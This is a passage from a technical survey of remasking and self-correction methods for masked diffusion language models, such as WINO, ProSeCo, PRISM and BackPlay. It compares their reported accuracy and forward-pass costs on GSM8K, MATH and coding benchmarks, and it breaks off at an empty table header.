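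The gain on reasoning was small. ReMDM raised LLaDA's accuracy on a three-number version of Countdown from 45.2% to 46.1%. One likely reason is that random remasking mostly reopens correct tokens. If 2% of the tokens in a draft are wrong, an average of 98 in every 100 reopened tokens were already correct, and the network could now get them wrong.

### WINO and its shadow tokens

A better detector would use the network's own probabilities. A token's leave-one-out confidence is the probability the network gives it when that token is hidden and the rest of the sequence is visible. This is a fairer test than the probability the network gives a visible token at its own position, because training never scored the network's output at visible positions and the token being tested is part of the input. Computing leave-one-out confidence directly takes one extra forward pass per token at every decoding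 step.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) approximate it within the normal pass in *Wide-In, Narrow-Out*. Their decoder, WINO, appends an extra mask, or "shadow", to the text for each position in the current block. Each shadow has the same position number as the token it checks, so the network predicts a token for that place in the text. The attention mask, the table that sets which positions can read which others, lets a shadow read everything except the token it checks. Real tokens can't read the shadows, so the ordinary predictions don't change.

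On each pass, WINO then does the following:

1. Run the network once on the text and its shadows.
2. Fill every masked position in the block where the best guess has a probability above a low threshold, between 0.5 and 0.7. If no guess qualifies, fill the most confident one.
3. Look up the probability that each shadow gives to the visible token it checks. Flag the token if this falls below a higher threshold, 0.9 in the original experiments.
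4. Apply the loop guard. If the decoder has flagged at least as many tokens as it filled on the previous pass, keep only the flags with the lowest probabilities, one fewer than that number.
5. Turn the flagged tokens back into masks.

The decoder repeats this until the block has no masks left. The low threshold lets many tokens in, and the high one removes the doubtful ones. The loop guard is in WINO's released code, and Frković and colleagues explain that without it the decoder could erase and restore the same tokens forever. The guard makes WINO remask fewer tokens than the previous pass filled, so the block always moves towards completion. For example, if the previous pass filled four tokens and the check flags six, WINO remasks only the worst three.

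In the pen problem, WINO can reopen a wrong token but may not correct it. After pass 2 the chain reads 6 × 4 = 26. Suppose the shadow gives 26 a probability of 0.5. That is below the threshold, so WINO blanks the 26. The network chose 26 because it was slightly more probable than 24, and the tokens that have appeared since (a full stop, a minus sign and a 5) give no information about the product. The model will therefore most likely put 26 back. A remasking after which the model restores the same token is called a flip-flop.

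Hong and colleagues tested WINO on LLaDA with answers of 256 tokens in blocks of 128. The baseline committed one token per pass, so it needed 256 passes.

| Test | Baseline accuracy (%) | WINO accuracy (%) | WINO passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.2 | 75.8 | 42 |
| MATH-500 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 74 |
| HumanEval | 37.8 | 42.1 | 93 |
| MBPP | 36.4 | 36.4 | 97 |
| Countdown | 24.2 | 33.2 | 106 |
| Sudoku | 14.2 | 15.2 | 132 |

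Without its check, and with a filling threshold of 0.6, WINO scored 70.3% on GSM8K in 35 passes. The check therefore raised accuracy by 5.5 points and added about seven passes. Nearly all the speedup came from filling many tokens at once.

One of their GSM8K examples shows an error that remasking can fix. The problem asks for the total age of three sisters aged 16 and two brothers, one aged 12 and the other twice as old. The standard decoder committed to a total of 96 while the steps leading up to it were still blank. It then filled them in with the false statement that the younger brother was also 24, which makes the ages add up to 96. WINO's draft also had a wrong total at a similar stage, 86, but WINO later changed it to the correct 84. The early total was a guess, and the steps filled in afterward supplied the information needed to correct it. The 26 in the pen problem is a harder case,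 since the whole sum was already there when the decoder filled in the answer.

In a follow-up, *Roll Out and Roll Back*, Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used WINO's corrections to train LLaDA to fill in tokens in the order WINO had finally settled them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose a little further, to 76.6%.

### Falling confidence, cached context and finished drafts

Saber, a decoder from October 2025, remasks the visible tokens whose probability has dropped most since the previous pass, on the theory that the newer context no longer supports them. *Saber* (2025) reports 45.1% on HumanEval, compared with 40.2% for WINO and 39.6% for Fast-dLLM, which commits every guess above a threshold. Saber's lead over ordinary decoding at one token per pass, which scored 43.3%, was smaller. ReMDM scored 20.7%.

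*Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026) introduced COVER, which needs no shadows. It masks a few tokens from the previous pass so that the network has to predict them again. Masking would normally hide these tokens from the other positions too, so COVER gives those positions stored copies of the network's internal data for the masked tokens. A correction at the masked positions stops the copies from leaking the original tokens back to them. COVER then keeps, replaces or remasks each token it checked. Its choice of tokens to check depends on how uncertain they are and how much they influence the rest.

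The methods so far revise while the text is still forming. Tian and colleagues instead use half of the passes to write a complete draft and the other half to revise it. Each revision pass masks a random subset of the answer's tokens and predicts them from the rest, with the masked share falling gradually from 80% to 40%. They argue that this suits the network because it was trained to fill random gaps in text. Revision also lets tokens that were first filled in during the same pass influence one another, which they could not do in that pass.

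Averaged over five benchmarks and budgets from 4 to 256 passes, this raised Dream's score from 29.0 to 34.6 and LLaDA's from 21.3 to 24.5. When Tian and colleagues drafted with 16 passes, LLaDA scored 22.9% on GSM8K, and four revision passes raised that to 48.4%. These gains are large, but they start from low scores. With a 64-pass draft and 128 revision passes, LLaDA reached 71.1%, still below the 73.2% of Hong and colleagues' plain baseline. Some of the gain comes from a penalty on ending the text early, which lengthens drafts and improved scores by about a quarter in relative terms. The number of tokens that change per pass tends to fall but doesn't reach zero, so the final text depends partly on when the decoder stops.

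### Whether to erase or overwrite

All these methods combine a detector with an action, so a better score doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, separated their effects by pairing several detectors with both actions on the same model, LLaDA2.1-mini. This 16-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA was also trained to overwrite visible tokens. By default, it replaces a token when it gives a different one a probability above 0.5.

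Yao's preferred method, token-to-mask refinement, remasks any token whose current probability is below 0.7. It can remask each token at most three times, and at most half of the eligible tokens in one pass. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with forward passes per generated token in brackets. An ordinary autoregressive model uses 1 pass per token.

| Detector | Overwrite | Remask |
|---|---|---|
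| None (no correction) | 86.6 (0.28) | – |
| A different token has a probability above 0.5 | 89.5 (0.26) | 89.8 (0.27) |
| Prediction shifts when some context is hidden | 87.1 (0.50) | 88.9 (0.46) |
| Current token's probability is below 0.7 | 89.4 (0.26) | 91.1 (0.58) |
| Random, 2% of tokens per pass | – | 87.1 (0.43) |
| Random, 10% of tokens per pass, up to 8 times each | – | 91.3 (2.88) |

Remasking beat overwriting with each detector, but only by 0.2 points with LLaDA2.1's own trigger. The clearest gap, 1.7 points, came with the low-probability detector, which also more than doubled the number of passes. Extra computation alone doesn't explain that gap, because overwriting still did not catch up when Yao gave it more passes by changing its thresholds. Random remasking matched the best targeted result but used about five times as much computation, so the main benefit of a good detector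 is reducing computation.

Overwriting misses some errors because it can change a token only when the model has a confident replacement. In one of Yao's examples, the model has written "eat" in a sentence about medicine that calls for "take". It gives "eat" a probability of 0.41 and "take" 0.25, so the overwriting rule keeps the wrong word. In another, the model gives "water" a probability of 0.27 and the existing "gasoline" 0.16, but a replacement needs 0.5. The low-probability detector flags both "eat" and "gasoline" because each is below 0.7. This reopens the tokens but doesn't guarantee a correction.

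The opposite failure is replacing a token too soon. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026), another write-up of the method, describes a question whose answer is 857. The model had written the 8 with a probability of only 0.11, and the 5 and 7 were still blank. The overwriting rule changed the 8 to a 6 with a probability of 0.64, which led to the wrong answer, 657. The remasking decoder blanked the 8, filled in the other digits first, and then predicted 8 with a probability of 0.94.

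Yao also tested a version that masks a token and refills it immediately, to see how much of the benefit comes from waiting. It scored 90.0%, compared with 89.4% for overwriting and 91.1% for delayed refilling. These scores are consistent with the idea that hiding the old token and waiting for more context both help, but neither increase was statistically significant. Allowing each token only one remask instead of three cut the gain over LLaDA2.1's own rule from about 1.6 points to 0.2.

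### Why a wrong token can be worse than a blank

One reason to erase a suspicious token is that the network treats a wrong token as evidence when predicting the others, whereas it can recognize a blank as missing information. *Targeted Remasking* tests this with the sentence "I went to [place] and visited the [blank] Tower", changing only the place. The table shows the probabilities that LLaDA2.1-mini gave for the name of the tower.

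| Place | Prediction for the tower |
|---|---|
| France | Eiffel, 0.97 |
| A mask | Eiffel, 0.82 |
| banana | Eiffel, 0.33 |
| Japan | Tokyo, 0.91 |

If the intended word is "France", writing "Japan" does more damage than writing "banana", because "Japan" leads the network to a confident wrong answer, while "banana" only makes it unsure. LLaDA2.1 learned to overwrite tokens by training on random substitutions, which resemble "banana", but a model's own errors are usually plausible, like "Japan". A wrong 26 in a chain of thought is also a plausible error. Later steps will use it, and the more of them do, the better it seems to fit.

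This example covers one sentence on one model, so it is only an illustration. Masking a correct token removes information, which here lowered the probability of "Eiffel" from 0.97 to 0.82. Remasking helps only if the detector is right often enough, or if the model reliably restores the correct tokens that were masked.

### What the corrections fix

Yao replaced LLaDA2.1's own overwriting with remasking and counted the answers that changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, 56 wrong answers became right and 35 right ones became wrong. Overwriting had got 1,182 of the 1,319 problems right, so the repair rate was about 41% and the break rate was about 3.0%, below the break-even rate of about 4.7%. The net gain of 21 problems is real but fragile, because a split this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time and Yao had chosen the settings on GSM8K itself. On CMATH, a set of Chinese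 primary-school maths problems, 25 answers improved and 19 got worse.

With the same settings, remasking did better than overwriting on 15 of 17 benchmarks, though many of the gains were under one point. It used 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes, and on seven benchmarks it needed more than one pass per token, which eliminates the speed advantage over autoregressive models.

*Targeted Remasking* used a stricter detector that reopens only tokens with a probability below 0.3, each at most once. Accuracy on CMATH rose by 5.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the other write-up, but from a much lower starting point (82.3% instead of 92.3%). On HumanEval+, a programming test, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, compared with a gain of 3.7 in the other write-up. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the settings and the evaluation.

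It also separates reasoning errors from copying errors on CMATH. Overwriting produced 194 wrong answers. In 155 of them, the chain of thought had reached the right result but the decoder garbled the final answer, for example by writing 188 instead of 18. Remasking repaired 92 of these 155 but introduced 30 new ones. On this test, remasking therefore reduced copying errors but barely changed the number of reasoning errors, which fell from 39 to 38.

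### Remasking against a stronger baseline

WINO differs from its original baseline by remasking and by filling every position above a threshold instead of one per pass. Fast-dLLM also fills positions adaptively but does not remask, so comparing WINO with it isolates the effect of remasking. Frković and colleagues made this comparison for WINO, Saber and COVER in June 2026.

They tested LLaDA and Dream on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP. All answers had 256 tokens, and the decoder always took the most probable token. They varied the filling threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 (for Saber, the remasking budget) and plotted accuracy against the number of forward passes, so the methods can be compared at the same number of passes. They ran these tests with blocks of 32 tokens, the usual choice, and of 128, the main setting in the original WINO experiments.

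At block length 32, remasking made almost no difference. WINO's best accuracy averaged about 0.4 points higher than Fast-dLLM's on LLaDA and 0.5 points higher on Dream. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.1 points for an accuracy near 80% on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and several points on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Saber and COVER gave no consistent improvement either. All three methods also took longer than Fast-dLLM, and on most datasets they reached their best accuracy later. WINO needed up to 1.3 times as long at the same threshold because of its shadows.

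At block length 128, WINO's average gain grew to about 1.3 points on LLaDA and 1.5 on Dream. On GSM8K with LLaDA it gained 3.6 points, close to the 3.5 points by which it beat a version without the check in Hong and colleagues' own experiment, at a filling threshold of 0.9. So the original result holds up in its original setting. But WINO at 128 still had lower top accuracy than Fast-dLLM at 32 and trailed it at almost every time budget. WINO seems to repair some of the damage that long blocks do to the filling order, but shorter blocks avoid that damage altogether. At block length 128, COVER gained about 0.8 points on LLaDA but lost about 5.7 on Dream, and Saber did slightly worse than Fast-dLLM on both.

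The same pattern appears in Hong and colleagues' results when the whole 256-token answer is decoded as a single block. WINO raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.3% to 58.2%, the largest gain in their maths tests, but plain decoding with two blocks reached 73.2%.

### Where the limit lies

Frković and colleagues largely rule out a weak detector as the explanation for such small gains. They ran a version of WINO that computed the true leave-one-out confidence, which took about 14 times as many passes. On HumanEval it did no better than the shadows, and the two methods agreed on the most probable token more than 96% of the time. Shadows only approximate the true confidence because, in a network with several layers, a token's neighbours carry information about it even when the shadow can't read it directly, but this hardly mattered in practice. However, using the network's ordinary probability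 at the visible position gave no gain over Fast-dLLM. Saber's detector relies on the same signal, which may partly explain its poor results.

On LLaDA, 75% to 90% of remasked positions got their original token back, and on Dream 80% to 95% did. Under random sampling, WINO remasked about 4% of positions, or around ten in a 256-token answer, so at these rates it would change about two tokens per answer or fewer. Yao found that only 1.2% of remasked positions received a different token in one configuration of token-to-mask refinement.

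Many of those flip-flops are harmless, since a correct token should come back. But the rate was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers, at 74.6% and 77.9% on GSM8K and 81.9% for both on MBPP.

Frković and colleagues tried several ways to break the pattern:

- **Remasking the neighbours too.** Later tokens might hold the old token in place because the network chose them to fit it. Blanking the tokens next to it, or those filled around the same time, left accuracy the same or lower, and often made flip-flops more common.
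- **Drawing the new token at random.** Sampling from the network's probabilities at the reopened positions, instead of taking the top choice, reduced flip-flops slightly and did not improve accuracy.
- **Changing the rule.** Different remasking thresholds, a different loop guard and a different attention mask for the shadows all gave similar results.

They attribute this to the network itself, which strongly favours the original token at that position whatever the decoder does around it. However, the neighbour test covers only nearby tokens, so it doesn't rule out a more distant step keeping an error in place.

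### When the decoder makes more mistakes

Remasking helps more when decoding produces more bad tokens, as it does with random sampling. In that setting, at block length 32, WINO raised accuracy (pass@1) by about 2.6 points on average. Pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, rose by about 0.7 points. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choices more random, the gains were 1.6 points for pass@1 and 0.3 for pass@64.

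The gain shrinks because remasking makes the answers more alike. Frković and colleagues measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when many tokens are possible and low when one dominates. On MATH-500, the positions that WINO remasked had an average entropy of 1.15 when the decoder first filled them and 0.43 when it last filled them. Lower entropy is good for a single answer, but picking the best of 64 answers works better when they differ. Reinforcement learning also depends on varied attempts, so the same effect might hurt it.

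The largest gain came from adding WINO to dUltra, which improved accuracy by about 3.2 points on average and added only about two passes. In dUltra, a trained module gives each masked position a probability of being filled, and the decoder fills positions at random according to those probabilities. dUltra reaches about 80% on GSM8K in around 20 passes, compared with about 50 passes for Fast-dLLM, but it sometimes commits tokens that a threshold would have held back. Here remasking corrects mistakes that the decoder introduced, where the network already predicts a better token.

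That fits the conclusion of Frković and colleagues that the model is the bottleneck. They suggest that masked training teaches the model only to fill blanks, and that changing the decoder can't easily override this. They expect effective remasking to need some retraining or a switch to uniform noise. Their analysis of flip-flops covers only WINO, and they did not test ReMDM.

Yao's comparison across models suggests that remasking helps more when a model has been trained to correct errors. With identical remasking settings, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.4 points on the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1-flash and by 0.8 points on RemeDi, both of which had this training. It fell by 0.3 points on Dream, which did not, and rose by less than 0.1 points on the base version of LLaDA.

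## Training models to correct their own tokens

The ordinary masked-diffusion loss ignores visible tokens, which limits what any remasking decoder can achieve. Researchers have tried three remedies: training the network on text that contains visible mistakes, adding a small module that flags doubtful tokens, and changing the noise so that visible tokens can be wrong from the start.

Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Learn from Your Mistakes* that training with the ordinary loss does little to prepare a model to correct its own tokens. They fine-tuned LLaDA's base model in the usual way, then let it overwrite its visible tokens with its new predictions during generation. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 60.4% on GSM8K and from 58.5% to 1.8% on HumanEval. It probably fell more on code because a single wrong token can break a program.

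### Training on the model's own drafts

Schiff and colleagues' remedy, ProSeCo, dates from February 2026 and adds a second run of the network to every training step:

1. Mask a random share of a correct text, as in ordinary training.
2. Run the network and compute the usual loss at the masked positions.
3. Build a complete draft from the network's top guess at every position, mistakes included.
4. Run the network on this draft and score its output at every position against the correct text.

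With LLaDA's linear noise schedule, the combined loss is

Loss = − E [ (1/t) × ( Σ log p(xᵢ | z) + Σ log p(xᵢ | y) ) ]

where z is the masked text and y is the draft. The first sum covers the masked positions and the second covers all positions. Training treats the draft as a fixed input, so the second sum does not change how the network writes drafts in step 3. Schiff and colleagues found that this kept training stable.

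If the draft in the pen problem contains 6 × 4 = 26, the network has to output 24 at a position where its input reads 26. Ordinary training never includes this task. Diffusion-of-Thought's scheduled sampling was similar, but it added noise to the faulty draft and used it in at most 5% of training examples. ProSeCo uses a noise-free draft every time.

The trained network fills in masks as usual, but when its input has none, it acts as a corrector. During generation, the decoder switches to correction at regular intervals. It provisionally fills every mask with the network's top prediction, then runs the network on the full draft, feeding each output into the next run until nothing changes or it reaches a preset number of runs. It then replaces the committed tokens with the corrected ones, masks the other positions again, and uses the corrector's last predictions to decide which masks to fill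 next.

With block decoding, the corrector can also change tokens in finished blocks, so a late step in a chain of thought can trigger a change in step 1. Ordinary block decoding doesn't allow this. However, the network has to process the whole sequence on every pass, without the cached data that normally reduce the computation for finished blocks.

Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA base model on about 400 billion tokens, most of them maths and code. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of forward passes per answer in brackets where they reported it.

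| Training and decoding | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9 (214) | 46.6 (259) | 58.5 (248) | 56.9 (290) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, twice as many steps | 89.6 | 48.1 | 62.8 | 56.4 |
| ProSeCo training, no correction during decoding | 91.4 | 52.0 | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| ProSeCo with correction, fast setting | 90.9 (120) | 49.6 (81) | 61.0 (61) | 62.7 (111) |
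| ProSeCo with correction, balanced setting | 91.3 (229) | 54.4 (321) | 70.1 (214) | 66.9 (219) |
| ProSeCo with correction, most accurate setting | 92.2 (343) | 55.1 (748) | 72.6 (499) | 69.3 (818) |

The second row makes the training compute comparable, since ProSeCo runs the network twice per training step. ProSeCo still does better on all four tests, even without any correction during decoding.

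On GSM8K, training accounts for 2.5 of the 3.3 points that separate ordinary fine-tuning from the most accurate setting. Correction added nothing at roughly the baseline's number of passes, and gaining the other 0.8 points took 1.6 times as many passes. On MATH, correction added 2.4 points in the balanced setting, which used 24% more passes than the baseline. On MBPP, by contrast, training alone hardly helped, while correction added 9.5 points with fewer passes than the baseline. The most accurate setting is the best of a sweep on the benchmarks themselves, which slightly inflates its scores.

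For written reasoning, most of the benefit seems to come from the network making fewer mistakes or handling them better, rather than from rewriting during generation. Schiff and colleagues suggest that training on its own imperfect text makes the network more robust to errors in its context, and that the extra loss may also limit overfitting by acting as a regulariser. Either way, the method plausibly targets exposure bias. They report only net accuracy, so the repair and break rates remain unknown.

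The speed gain is clearer. In the fast setting, which fills four to eight tokens per pass, ProSeCo beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four tests while using between a quarter and just over half as many passes.

### Training on planted errors

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, also train on visible mistakes, but they insert them at random. They built the Code Revision Benchmark to test correction itself. It takes correct Python programs and replaces one to five tokens with others of the same kind, swapping operators for operators, numbers for numbers, and variable names for other names in the same function. For example, "n % k == 0" becomes "n % k != 0". The benchmark keeps only programs that then fail their tests. The location of each error is known, and running the program shows whether a repair worked.

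The decoder repairs a program by masking every token to which the network gives a probability of 0.9 or less, then predicting those tokens again. The existing models were poor at locating errors. In programs with one wrong token, LLaDA gave that token the lowest probability in only 17.8% of cases, and Dream in only 9.4%. Dream still repaired 77.6% of these programs after one round, but 73.2% after four, so the later rounds broke more programs than they fixed.

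In training, Zhang and colleagues mask a random share of the tokens and replace 10% of the remaining visible tokens with random wrong ones. The loss is

Loss = mean of −log p(xᵢ | z) over masked positions + 0.1 × mean of −log p(xᵢ | z) over planted errors

The second term lowers the probability of the wrong token at a position and raises the probability of the correct one. Visible tokens that are already correct do not contribute to the loss.

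They then compared this loss with ordinary fine-tuning on LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter base model, using the same data and 2,000 training steps for both. The table shows the results, in percent, for programs with one wrong token.

| Training | Wrong token has the lowest probability | Repaired after 1 round | Repaired after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary masked loss | 15.2 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
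| With planted errors | 60.8 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

After one round, the new loss led by about 12 points with the same amount of compute. Most of the later drop comes from a formatting problem on one of the four datasets, where the model often wrote a marker that opens a code block on the blank first line, and the scoring then counted the program as empty. The model learned to assign a low probability to wrong tokens and usually a high probability to a particular replacement. At planted errors, the token in place had an average probability of 0.19, compared with 0.97 for correct tokens, while the model's top choice averaged 0.87.

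Zhang and colleagues left correct tokens out of the loss because training on them made the network confident at more positions, so fewer errors fell below the decoder's 0.9 confidence threshold. When they added a small loss on correct tokens to a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the repair rate fell from 20.4% after one round to 18.2% after four, compared with 20.5% after four rounds without it. The difference is small and comes from one training run for each version. ProSeCo does include correct tokens in its loss, and it may avoid this problem because its decoder overwrites tokens without a threshold.

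Random errors are easier to detect than a model's own, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with wrong tokens drawn from the base model's five most likely predictions at each position. The base model assigned these wrong operators about 975 times the probability of randomly chosen ones. At 0.5 billion parameters, the model trained on planted errors kept 72% of its lead in repairs after four rounds, but only about half of its lead in ranking the wrong token lowest. The benefit of training on random errors therefore carries over partly to plausible ones.

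The ability to repair a planted error did not transfer to the models' own failed programs. Almost none became correct, whichever loss the model had trained on. These programs were much harder to repair than ones with a single planted error because they differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, and the decoder can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

Gains on fresh generation were smaller. A 16-billion-parameter model scored 47.8% on MATH-500 when fine-tuned with planted errors and 44.6% when fine-tuned without them. Each score comes from a single run, with a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so the gap may be due to chance. The gain on prealgebra problems, from 57.1% to 62.6%, is more convincing. At 8 billion parameters, neither kind of fine-tuning improved fresh generation over the base model.

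### Adding a scorer that flags doubtful tokens

A network that can spot a wrong token need not also change how it writes. PRISM, a method from October 2025, adds a small module, or head, that gives each visible token a quality score. Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIRA*, give its definition. If y is the current text and xᵢ the correct token at position i, the quality of the token yᵢ is

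qᵢ = P( xᵢ = yᵢ | y with position i masked )

This is the leave-one-out confidence that WINO approximates with its shadow tokens. PRISM trains its head on partly denoised texts, labelling each token 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it doesn't, so the head learns to output the probability that a token matches. Training also includes the ordinary masked loss, so the network keeps learning to generate text.

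A learned score has the advantage of needing no shadows. But computing the leave-one-out confidence exactly did not help WINO in the June 2026 re-evaluation, so a better estimate of that confidence is unlikely to be enough.

On each pass, PRISM runs the network once to get both the quality scores and the predictions for the masked positions. It then masks the visible tokens with the lowest scores and fills some of the existing blanks. The network predicts those blanks while the doubtful tokens are still visible, so in the pen problem, PRISM could mask the 26 in 6 × 4 = 26 and fill the next blank with 26 in the same pass.

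NAVIRA, Fomenko and colleagues' variant, uses two passes. The first scores the tokens, the decoder masks the doubtful ones, and the second predicts from the cleaned text. NAVIRA also replaces PRISM's fixed choice of the lowest scores with a random draw, in which the chance of masking token i is proportional to

exp(−sᵢ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the head's raw score and τ is a temperature that rises during generation. When τ is low, masking concentrates on the tokens the head scores worst. Raising τ spreads masking over more tokens, so the model is less likely to keep masking the same few positions, some of which hold rare but correct words.

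Fomenko and colleagues compared the methods on a 170-million-parameter model that generated text without a prompt. They gave each method the same total number of forward passes, including NAVIRA's extra pass per step. With 128 passes, two-pass scoring without the random draw cut perplexity from PRISM's 25.8 to 12.2, while the entropy of the tokens, a measure of their diversity, fell only from 5.17 to 4.93. With 1,024 passes, perplexity fell to 1.9, but entropy fell to 2.9, which indicates repetitive text. A temperature schedule raised entropy somewhat, to 3.3. Repetition would be a serious failure in a chain of thought, but the experiments included no reasoning tasks, so these results are evidence only about fluency.

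*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the generator and trains only the head, so the head learns from the same kinds of errors it will encounter in use. PRISM also updates part of the generator, so the errors its head learns from keep changing.

BackPlay also chooses its training errors to resemble a common situation in diffusion decoding, where a guess made with little context turns out to be wrong once more text appears. For each training text, it does the following:

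1. Mask part of the text.
2. Mask more of it, and have the frozen generator guess the missing tokens.
3. Copy some of the most confident guesses into the lightly masked text.
4. Train the head to label each visible token right or wrong.

The wrong early total in the sisters-and-brothers problem was a guess of this kind.

During generation, the decoder checks the visible tokens every few passes and masks a small number of those with the highest error scores. It keeps a short list of recently masked positions and does not mask them again for a while, which prevents it from repeatedly masking and restoring the same token. The head computes the scores from data produced by the ordinary forward pass, so scoring needs no extra pass.

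Liu and colleagues tested LLaDA 8B on GSM8K with different numbers of tokens filled per pass. They also ran two controls, one that masked randomly chosen tokens and one whose head was trained on random wrong tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of passes in brackets.

| Method | 1 token per pass | 3 tokens per pass | 5 tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 75.4 (160) | 61.3 (52) | 47.7 (37) |
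| Random remasking | 75.8 (338) | 66.6 (75) | 51.1 (41) |
| Head trained on random errors | 75.7 (158) | 63.6 (53) | 49.4 (36) |
| BackPlay | 76.7 (246) | 70.8 (66) | 59.5 (40) |

BackPlay helps most when the decoder fills many tokens at once and so makes more errors. At one token per pass, it gained 1.3 points but needed about 50% more passes. When both methods used about 40 passes, BackPlay scored 59.5% and plain decoding, at four tokens per pass, scored 56.2%. The speed gain is also modest. BackPlay at three tokens per pass matched plain decoding at two with 16% fewer passes.

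The head trained on random errors used almost exactly as many passes as plain decoding, so it probably flagged very few tokens. The "Japan" and "banana" test suggested the same weakness.

Freezing the generator mattered less. On a model with 1 billion parameters, BackPlay scored 63.5% on GSM8K, and a version that trained the generator and head together scored 62.6%. The gap is about 11 of the 1,319 problems, too few to settle whether freezing helps. Liu and colleagues did not reproduce PRISM under the same conditions, so their results don't show whether BackPlay or PRISM corrects better.

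*Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RemeDi, a model built from LLaDA that gives the scorer a larger role. A second stream of network layers produces a confidence score for every position, masked or visible. On each pass, the decoder keeps only the highest-scoring positions and masks the rest, so a committed token can be masked again on any later pass. The number of positions it keeps rises steadily, which guarantees that the text gets finished.

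RemeDi corrupts its training texts by masking each token with probability t and replacing each remaining token with a random one with probability 0.4 × t(1 − t), which peaks at 10% when t = 0.5. The scorer's target is 1 for a correct visible token and 0 for a wrong one. For a masked position, the target is the probability that the network gives to the right token, so the score also measures whether the position is ready to be filled. A reinforcement learning stage follows, similar to DCoLT's except that the model can also mask committed tokens again.

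The finished model scored 89.1% on GSM8K, compared with 78.3% for LLaDA. But it had also received much more training, so most of that gap is weak evidence about the effect of remasking. With the same data and training settings, the remasking version scored 83.6% on GSM8K and 42.7% on MATH-500, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.1% and 40.1%. The remasking version solved about 7 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 13 more of the 500 MATH-500 problems.

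RemeDi remasks far more often than WINO. On MATH-500, it remasked about 9 times per 32-token block on the easiest problems and 14 times on the hardest, where accuracy was 19%. The scorer therefore responds to difficulty, but the counts don't measure how many of the remasked tokens were wrong or how many were filled in again with the same token.

### Noise that can make visible tokens wrong

The methods described so far keep the usual masking process and add to it. GIDD, from March 2025, changes the process itself by replacing some tokens with masks and others with random tokens during training. The loss covers every position, visible or masked, so the network learns both to fill in masked tokens and to correct visible ones. The decoder may then change any token on any pass.

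SCDD, the mixed-noise model by Wang and colleagues, sets the rates of the two kinds of noise independently, whereas GIDD ties them together. In SCDD's forward process, a mask never turns back into a token, so in the reverse process a token never turns back into a mask. The decoder corrects a visible token by replacing it directly, which takes one pass instead of the two that a remasking method needs.

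The noise schedule controls how quickly this happens. Recall that ρ is the probability that an unmasked token has kept its identity. Suppose a pass moves ρ from an earlier value ρₜ up to ρₛ, and the network is certain that a visible token is wrong and knows the right one. For a large vocabulary, Bayes' rule then gives the chance that this pass makes the repair as

(ρₛ − ρₜ) / (1 − ρₜ)

If ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, half of such errors get fixed, and the last pass, where ρ reaches about 1, fixes nearly all the rest. The formula assumes the network is certain, which is a strong assumption for plausible mistakes.

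Wang and colleagues trained an SCDD model about the size of GPT-2. They report that it has lower perplexity than earlier models, with no loss of diversity, when generating many tokens in parallel. Their evidence, like NAVIRA's, concerns fluency. Schiff and colleagues compare methods more broadly on free text generation, using roughly the same number of forward passes for each. The table gives their MAUVE scores.

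| Method | 128 passes | 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masked diffusion | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.403 |
| PRISM | 0.118 | 0.527 |
| GIDD | 0.268 | 0.356 |
| ProSeCo | 0.295 | 0.604 |

On one measure of fluency, GIDD does well with few passes and gains little from more, though its results are not strictly comparable because its texts were half as long as the others. On the other measure, perplexity, it was the worst of the five in both settings, at 95.1 and 76.1, compared with 61.5 and 51.3 for ordinary masked diffusion.

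The best controlled test of mixed noise on reasoning comes from the same study. Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA with masks and random tokens in the style of GIDD, on the same data as ProSeCo. With correction switched on, this model scored 89.0% on GSM8K and 48.5% on MATH. Ordinary fine-tuning for twice as many steps did about as well, at 89.6% and 48.1%. ProSeCo scored higher than both even without correction, at 91.4% and 52.0%. This fits the BackPlay result that training on a model's own errors works better than training on random ones.

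LLaDA2.1 brought mixed noise to models with 16 and 100 billion parameters in February 2026. It pairs this training with token editing, the overwriting rule that Yao compared with remasking. In Yao's GSM8K results, turning editing on added 2.9 points and used slightly fewer passes. This is one of the clearest gains on reasoning problems from rewriting visible tokens at a matched number of passes. It may overstate the value of editing, though, because LLaDA2.1 was trained to decode with the rule and may fill in rough guesses that only editing corrects. Some of the gain could also come from fixing copying errors, which were common in Yao's CMATH results, rather than reasoning errors.

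### Extra passes that change almost nothing

Uniform noise on its own gives a model the most freedom to revise, since it can change any token. In *Sumi*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether a model trained this way does revise its tokens. They trained Sumi, a 7-billion-parameter model, from scratch with uniform noise on 1.5 trillion tokens. It scored 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 13.5% for the autoregressive Llama 2 of the same size, so it can do some arithmetic reasoning.

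Ye and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps the decoder correct its answers. They took 30 questions from each of four tasks and let the decoder continue after it had written a full answer, giving it up to eight times the usual number of passes.

| Task | Revision steps that overwrote a token | Final tokens that differ from the first draft | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
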